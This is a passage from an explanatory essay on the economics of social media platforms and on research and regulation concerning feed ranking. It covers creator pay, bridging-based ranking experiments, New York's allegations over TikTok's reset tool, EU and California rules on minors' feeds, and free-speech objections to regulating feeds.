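The trainer company's accounts would look the same either way. The disagreement is about Marx's theory of where value comes from, so more information about Instagram's finances would not resolve it. People who don't accept that theory can still ask whether users get a fair share of the benefits and have any say in how the platform runs.

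### Zuboff's alternative

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff argues that users are the source of a raw material, not workers. Companies record what people do, use some of the record to improve the service and keep the rest, which she calls behavioural surplus. They use this surplus to predict what people will do next, and sell the predictions to business customers. Zuboff also rejects the saying that users are the product, and compares them instead to an elephant that poachers have killed for its ivory.

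Her account fits the data people leave unintentionally, such as how long they hesitate over a video. It fits posts less well, since a person who spends a weekend editing a film has plainly made something. Surplus data is also hard to separate from useful data in a feed, because the feed uses what someone watched to choose both the next video and the next advertisement.

The two theories imply different remedies. If users are unpaid workers, paying them would correct at least part of the injustice. If the injustice is that companies watch people to predict and influence them, payment would give people a reason to accept more surveillance.

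### What an hour of use brings in

The amount of money involved is easier to establish than its meaning:

revenue per hour = revenue for the year ÷ hours of use in the year

Fuchs multiplied Facebook's own figure for January 2011, 10.5 billion minutes of use a day, by 365 to get 63.875 billion hours for the year. That is as much time as 35 million people spend in full-time jobs in a year. Facebook's revenue of $3.711 billion, some of which did not come from advertising, works out to about 6 cents per hour of use, and its profit of $1 billion to less than 2 cents.

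The sums have grown. Meta reported about $196 billion in advertising revenue for 2025, and about 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day that December. That is roughly $55 a person. Meta's results do not give total hours, so the hourly figure depends on how long people spend on all its apps together:

| Assumed use per day | Hours per year | Advertising revenue per hour |
|---|---|---|
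| 30 minutes | 183 | 30 cents |
| 1 hour | 365 | 15 cents |
| 2 hours | 730 | 8 cents |

These figures are world averages, and an American user brings in several times as much as the average user elsewhere. They are also revenue before costs, so Meta could not pay out the full amount and still run the apps.

On any of these assumptions, the average user would earn very little, even if Meta handed over everything. This supports Arvidsson and Colleoni's point that sharing out one company's profits would not change many lives. Fuchs proposed a broader measure, a tax of perhaps 1–5% on the profits of all companies to help fund a basic income.

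How much a platform earns from each hour of a user's time does not show whether it exploits them. An employer who makes only a few cents from each hour of someone's work may still be treating them unjustly, and a newspaper may earn a lot from each reader without anyone considering its readers employees.

The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' early survey wanted an average of $47 to stop using Instagram for four weeks. That is nearly as much as Meta earns from the average person in a year across all its apps. American students are worth more than average to advertisers, but the comparison still suggests that many users get more from the service than the company gets from them. However, it overstates the benefit to users, because part of the $47 is compensation for being left out while everyone else stays.

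### What platforms pay creators

Some users earn money. YouTube gives creators 55% of the advertising revenue from their ordinary videos. In 2023 it also began to share revenue from Shorts, at 45% of the amount it allocates to creators. To qualify under that year's rules, a channel needed 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or 10 million Shorts views in 90 days.

TikTok began paying creators in 2020 from a fixed fund, so the payment for each view could fall as more creators joined. It later moved to a scheme for videos longer than a minute, open to people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the previous month. Instagram has relied more on bonuses that it can withdraw. It stopped its main bonus programme for Reels in the United States in 2023, and many of its creators depend on brand deals.

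When creators are paid by views, their incomes are as unequal as their view counts, and the entry requirements widen the gap. Suppose advertisements on YouTube bring in $5 per thousand views. A channel with 2 million views a month generates $10,000, of which its owner receives $5,500. A channel with 2,000 views a month and 300 subscribers generates $10, but its owner receives nothing because the channel doesn't meet the entry requirements.

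Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that about 4% of the world's 50 million creators earned more than $100,000 a year, and that most creators' income came from brands rather than platforms. Some of the other 96% post for fun and never expected to be paid. Others work long hours in the hope of joining the top group, and the feed's ranking strongly influences whether they succeed.

Small YouTube channels fit Fuchs's argument best. Since 2020, YouTube's terms have allowed it to run advertisements on videos by people outside its payment programme and keep all the money. The owners of these channels make their videos on purpose, and YouTube can sell advertising on those videos and already pays other people for the same kind of work.

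## Can feeds be ranked differently, and who gets to decide?

A platform could pay all its users and still rank posts by engagement. To change the ranking, the company would have to change what its value model rewards. Researchers have tested several alternative rankings on real feeds, and some slightly reduced hostility between political opponents.

For now, companies decide how to rank feeds, and users can adjust the ranking with a few controls. Governments in Europe and the United States are trying to restrict how companies rank feeds, mostly to protect children and teenagers.

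### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts valued by people who usually disagree. Suppose a town is arguing about replacing parking spaces with a cycle lane, and its residents are evenly divided. A platform predicts how many people on each side would value three posts:

| Post | Supporters | Opponents | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke about selfish drivers | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
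| A map of where drivers could still park | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% |
| A complaint about reckless cyclists | 10% | 70% | 40% | 10% |

The joke has the highest average. A personalised ranking would show the joke to supporters and the complaint to opponents. A simple bridging formula uses the lower figure:

bridging score = smaller of the two groups' predicted approval

The map now comes first for everyone, although neither side likes it best. Multiplying the two shares would also put the map first, at 0.18 compared with 0.09 for the joke and 0.07 for the complaint.

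This formula has weaknesses. A photograph of a puppy might score 80% with both groups and push the debate out of the feed. Both groups might also enjoy a false rumour about the mayor, since approval does not measure accuracy. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a ranking built around supporters and opponents of the cycle lane could bury a post by a wheelchair user whose problem with the plan interests neither side.

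"Bridging" can also mean ranking posts by their qualities, regardless of who likes them. Such a system uses a language model to score posts for compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning, and moves the high-scoring ones up.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested a narrower change in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). For ten days, a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in participants' feeds on X. This shifted people's feelings by about two degrees on the 100-degree thermometer. Stray and colleagues put the reduction in polarization at 2.1 degrees.

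Guess and colleagues, on Facebook and Instagram, and Gauthier and colleagues, on X, had switched whole feeds to or from chronological order and found no such effect. One possible reason is that a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, for example, it reduced uncivil posts but increased political ones. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the position of the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility. Their experiment ran for ten days, which is too short to show whether the effect would last.

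### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested rankings for much longer, from September 2024 to February 2025. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose new rankings and chose three with help from a panel of judges. They added two of their own, which used software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that partly funded those two tests. The browser extension applied the five rankings to desktop feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X. Participants did not know which ranking they had.

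| Ranking | How it changed the feed | Effect on the polarization index, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took a position people would not expect | Not significant |
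| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones on such issues that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics that matched the person's feed, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Diverse Approval is closest to the cycle-lane example. It avoids the puppy problem because the replacement posts must also be about political or social issues.

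All five estimates pointed towards less polarization. Overall, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations and the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. General trust in people also rose, by 1.7 points out of 100.

Adding a penalty for toxic posts may have helped, but the experiment does not establish that it did. The ranking with the penalty had a significant effect and the one without it did not, but the difference between the two was small enough to be chance.

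The pooled result is also not very secure. The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and the effect on polarization passed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one of the ten would pass it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Similar results from other experiments, including the one by Piccardi and colleagues, make chance a less likely explanation. Stray and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people subscribed to news outlets from the other side and became less polarized by about one degree.

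Many people also left before the end. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the final sample, and only 3,739 responded to the last survey. The researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups, which supports comparing their results. But 62% of the sample were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so the average effect might differ in a more politically balanced sample.

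### The cost in time and enjoyment

The new rankings changed the time that people spent on each platform by a few seconds a day:

| Platform | Change in daily active time on desktop |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes (22 seconds less) |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes (12 seconds less) |
| X | +0.32 minutes (19 seconds more) |

The increase in time spent on X suggests that its ranking was not already keeping people there for as long as possible, at least on desktop. If it had been, any change to the ranking should have reduced that time. Stray and colleagues conclude that a ranking can be better for society without reducing engagement on the platform.

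That conclusion is weaker for rankings meant to bridge groups. Diverse Approval was the only ranking that reduced time on X, and it had no significant effect on polarization. In the experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding toxic posts also reduced use. A company can therefore expect the effect on use to depend on the ranking and the platform.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on a four-question index. Most of this decline came from two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts the person had not chosen to follow. The researchers suggest that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued, or that people found bad news and challenges to their views unpleasant. The ranking that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down reduced polarization without a measurable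 decline in experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

### Do effects this small matter?

The effect on one person is very small. Earlier experiments tried to reduce polarization by, for example, asking people to read a message or talk to an opponent. They narrowed the thermometer gap by 5.4 degrees on average, according to a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But most used a single session, and the review raised doubts about whether the effects lasted or could reach many people. A platform can change a ranking for all its users at once and leave it in place for years.

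Small average shifts can affect a lot of people. Suppose a platform has 100 million users, their hostility follows a bell curve, and the most hostile 5% are above some threshold. If everyone's hostility score falls by 0.027 standard deviations, about 4.7% remain above the threshold, which is roughly 270,000 fewer people. This assumes that the most hostile users respond as much as everyone else, which may be wrong.

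A platform may also be able to achieve more than the experiment did, since it could change the feed on phones too and give creators a reason to write more constructive posts. But creators would also have a reason to imitate constructive language without changing their message, as they now use coded words to avoid suppression. The indirect effects through creators could therefore be larger or could wear off, and an experiment on individuals cannot show which.

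A bigger doubt is whether warmer feelings lead to anything else. The rankings had no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy with the other side. They also did not improve well-being or knowledge of the news, even when the ranking added news. Researchers disagree about whether affective polarization weakens support for democracy. Reducing it may still be worthwhile if doing so has few drawbacks, but the evidence does not show that a new ranking would resolve political conflict.

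There is also an ethical objection, since a company that can make people feel warmer towards their opponents is influencing their politics. Stray and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aim to make conflict more constructive, not to remove it. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues showed that ranking by engagement also influences people, so keeping the present ranking does not avoid the problem. But a company that deliberately changes users' attitudes should at least tell them what it is trying to do.

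### Buttons, topics and chosen feeds

Another approach is to let people adjust their own feeds. The simplest control is the "not interested" button, which can have a strong effect on paper. In the weights that X published in August 2026, "not interested" counts for −43.2 and a like for 0.5. If the predicted probability that a user will press the button rises from 0.1% to 1%, the post loses about 0.39 points:

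43.2 × (0.01 − 0.001) = 0.39

That is as much as it would lose if the probability of a like fell by 78 percentage points. But pressing the button on one football clip does little unless the model predicts that the user would also press it on the next. The Xiaohongshu user who kept seeing World Cup posts after choosing "not interested" had to block accounts one by one.

Topic settings let people describe what they want in general. Instagram, for example, lets people see the topics its software has inferred from their activity on Reels and ask for more or less of each. A person who is trying to stop gambling can reject betting videos even if they always watch them to the end, a preference their viewing records wouldn't show. This only works if the company gives the stated preference more weight than the watch time.

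On Bluesky, users can switch among many feeds, including ones that other people have built, without losing their account or followers or having to persuade the company to change its ranking. Some people could use that choice to see only their own side. Most people may also never choose a feed. About three-quarters of the participants in the X experiment were using the default algorithmic feed when it began.

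The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on how online platforms manage risks, requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. TikTok users in the EU can therefore turn personalisation off. In Masciantonio and Gugushvili's experiment, doing so reduced problematic use but did not measurably improve mental health, which suggests that the option can help some people. But people have to find the option first, and the feed they get may be much less interesting.

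### The alleged placebo tests

Users also have to trust that a control works. TikTok's "Algo Refresh" tool is supposed to reset recommendations for users who want to avoid unwanted or harmful videos. New York alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. According to Novak Jones, the state says these users believed they had reset their feeds, while TikTok compared them with people who had the working tool to study time on the site and advertising revenue.

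The lawsuit, which New York's attorney general brought in 2024, also quotes an internal message from a TikTok product manager responsible for digital well-being. The manager wrote that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". New York also alleges that even the working tool changed recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok told users that it reset the algorithm.

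The scientific purpose of a placebo group is to isolate the reset button's effect. People who press the button may already have decided to use the app less, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate that effect. Comparing them with people who pressed a button that does nothing avoids this problem. But patients in a medical trial agree in advance that they may receive a placebo. If New York's account is correct, TikTok's users had no such warning, and some were trying to get away from videos that were harming them.

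TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. It says keeping young users safe is a priority and that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to see how they work in practice. The court has not yet decided whether the state's account is true. The tests are separate from the withheld-safeguard experiment, although the state includes both in its case.

### The European cases against TikTok

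The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has made two preliminary findings against TikTok's design. TikTok can contest both before the Commission makes a final decision. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover.

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how its addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system, could harm users (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). According to the Commission, TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also thought that users could dismiss TikTok's time-limit tools too easily, and that parental controls required too much time and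 skill from parents.

The European Commission based this view on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and replies to its questions, along with published research and interviews with experts on behavioural addiction. It wants TikTok to change the app's basic design, for example by switching off infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. TikTok rejected the findings and said it would challenge them.

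The second finding, of 6 November 2026, concerns rabbit holes. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission says that the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It again objects to how TikTok assessed the risk and how the company responded.

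Independent audits support the claim that TikTok's feeds become narrower, and experiments on other platforms support the claim that people use social media more than they intend. The evidence that feeds cause lasting harm to users' health is much weaker.

This weakness matters less under the DSA than in a claim for damages, where the person suing usually has to prove that the company caused their injury. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to users, so the Commission can win by showing that TikTok's assessment and precautions were inadequate. But the lack of evidence makes it hard to choose a remedy. The experiments that switched off personalisation on TikTok did not change scrolling or introduce breaks, so they cannot show how much those measures would help.

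### The KIDS Act and engagement signals

In September 2026 the Commission also proposed a new law, the KIDS Act, with more specific rules. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) explains that the DSA already requires platforms to keep minors safe, but in very general terms. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on how to do this, and the KIDS Act would make some of that advice binding.

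Article 10 concerns recommender systems. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, lists four obligations towards users under 18. Platforms would have to:

- give the most weight to preferences that the user has stated
- switch off, by default, recommendations based on implicit engagement signals from the minor's behaviour
- stop using personal data from outside the service
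- avoid suggesting content that puts minors at risk, including when the risk comes from seeing it repeatedly.

An implicit signal is something the system infers from behaviour, such as how long a person watched a video. Suppose a 16-year-old chooses football and cooking as topics but watches every dieting clip to the end. TikTok's current system would probably recommend more dieting clips. Under the proposed rule, it would have to rely mainly on the two chosen topics unless someone had changed its default settings.

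The line between implicit and explicit signals is not always clear. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, commenting on the 2025 guidelines, describes actions such as scrolling and clicking as implicit signals, and actions such as choosing preferences or answering surveys as explicit ones. A like falls between the two, since the user presses the button deliberately but may only want to encourage a friend. Platforms will have a strong incentive to define "explicit" broadly.

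The rule would remove the signal that most influenced TikTok's feed in the audit by Mosnar and colleagues. Teenagers might then spend less time on the feed, as users of the random feed did in Kalra's experiment. The feed might also be duller, or rely more on what is popular with everyone. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants regulators to go further and require systems to serve "long-term user value", meaning what people would want on reflection. That is a better aim than engagement, but it is harder to measure every few seconds.

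Article 9 would prohibit designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Its examples, according to Galissaire, include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications that pull minors back to the app. Under a separate age rule, children would generally need to be 15 to open their own account on most social media and video platforms. Parents could set up a limited account for a 13- or 14-year-old, with at most an hour's use a day.

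These rules would also affect adults. Galissaire notes that the protections apply unless the platform has established that a user is over 18, so adults who do not want to prove their age could receive the feed meant for teenagers. In *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*, Dreyer points out that the age limit covers accounts but not watching without one, which YouTube allows. The proposal does not cover private messaging services, although much of the risk from strangers' messages arises there.

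The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the proposal before it becomes law, and they may change it. Members of the Parliament have shown some support for strict rules. Its consumer protection committee voted earlier, by 32 to 5 with 9 abstentions, to call for a default ban on the most harmful addictive practices, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

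### California's feed laws

California already restricts personalised feeds for minors. Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, describes a 2024 law, SB 976, that prohibits platforms from showing users under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. By default, minors may use such a feed for only an hour a day. Platforms must also let parents set a non-personalised feed as the default. From January 2027, platforms must check whether their Californian users are adults.

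TikTok, Meta and Google each challenged the law in November 2025. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose denied TikTok's request to block it, so the company has to follow it while the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considers its appeal. In an earlier case brought by the trade group NetChoice, courts had blocked other parts of the law, including limits on notifications and a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default.

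Meta also tried to stop the state from enforcing the consent rule. It told a court that it would otherwise have to "fundamentally transform its services", according to MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026).

A second California law, AB 1709, is stricter than SB 976, which lets parents allow a 15-year-old to have a personalised feed. AB 1709 bans these feeds for anyone under 16, whatever their parents decide. Google, Meta and TikTok have challenged it too. Rijo (2026), in *California fines platforms up to $50,000 per child served addictive feeds*, reports that the penalties also cover autoplay and that only the state can enforce them.

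### Lawsuits and settlements in the United States

States have also sued platforms under existing laws, mainly accusing them of designing addictive products and misleading the public about safety. In August 2026, Meta settled with a coalition of 52 attorneys general during a trial. The terms include a default limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook for users under 18, according to ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). The settlement needed court approval.

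Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and some US territories up to $17.1 billion (News From The States, *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, 2026). A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion (American Enterprise Institute, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

Carville and Mekelburg report that $5.3 billion of Meta's payment is due only if TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, make similar changes and comparable contributions. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026) names TikTok and YouTube instead. Either way, the condition gives states a financial reason to press Meta's competitors for the same terms. It also reduces the risk that Meta will lose teenagers to a competitor by making its apps less absorbing.

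TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026, in the first state case against it due for trial. It agreed to pay up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there. New York's case and others are still pending. Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube also face thousands of lawsuits from individual users, school districts and states, most of which the courts have grouped together.

Settlements can change feeds sooner than a final judgment would, but they do not establish whether the feeds caused harm. Meta's payment does not prove that its feeds harmed teenagers, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

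### Is a ranking free speech?

The main legal objection to regulating feeds in the United States is that a ranking is a form of speech. TikTok argues that its For You feed is its own editorial expression, like a newspaper's choice of stories. According to its complaint, which Rijo describes, Americans uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025, far more than anyone could sort through. Some selection is therefore unavoidable, and TikTok says the US Constitution protects its choices from the government.

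The US Supreme Court partly supported this view in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treating a platform's selection of posts as expression when the platform applies its own content standards. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave.

Real feeds combine editorial judgments with predictions about viewers. A platform expresses a view when it decides to remove violent videos or limit posts about dieting. It is harder to see what view it expresses by predicting that one viewer will watch a sourdough video for 14 seconds. TikTok could reply that people chose the signals and weights behind that prediction. X's published code shows that engineers make many such choices by hand, but most concern which responses to count rather than which ideas to promote.

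California's reply is mainly about harm. In an October 2026 filing to the Ninth Circuit, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called personalised feeds "habit-forming, addictive" and harmful to children in many ways, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026). One could also reply that SB 976 leaves every video available. A teenager can still search for a video or follow its creator, and the law applies to personalised feeds whatever opinions they contain.

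But such laws may still limit speech in practice. A creator without followers depends on recommendations to reach anyone, and a teenager may never find a video if they have to search for it by name. Age checks can also discourage adults who want to remain anonymous. *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* (Calvert, 2026) argues that AB 1709 is deeply flawed and that the courts should block it.

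If a court decides that a law restricts speech, the state needs a stronger justification for it, so the quality of the evidence matters. The state can point to experiments showing that personalisation increases use, but the evidence on concentration and mental health is weaker or mixed. A chronological feed is not clearly safer, as Facebook's contained more material from untrustworthy sources than its algorithmic feed did.

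A company can also agree to things that a government could not impose on it. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee who is suing the company, argues in *Meta's Agreed Child Safety Rules and How Congress Makes Them Law* (2026) that Meta's settlement proves its safety measures are feasible, but that a broad law requiring the same measures would not survive constitutional review.

Bridging-based ranking would be especially hard to impose by law. A government that required platforms to favour posts liked by supporters of both main parties would be promoting some political messages over others, and could disadvantage people who reject both parties. A rule that let users choose their ranking would be easier to defend, because the government would not decide which posts come first.

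American politicians have made similar objections to the European rules. In early 2026 the House Judiciary Committee accused the European Commission of running a censorship campaign by pressing platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide. Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* also quotes Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, who welcomed the Commission's scrutiny of recommender systems because she thinks platforms use them to manipulate users' free choice.

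The censorship charge is weak against the February finding on TikTok, since a screen break interrupts videos regardless of their subject. It is stronger against the November finding, where the Commission objects to repeated videos about particular subjects, such as sadness and body image. To comply, TikTok would have to decide which videos belong to those subjects, and it could hide videos that help people recover from an eating disorder along with those that make the illness worse.
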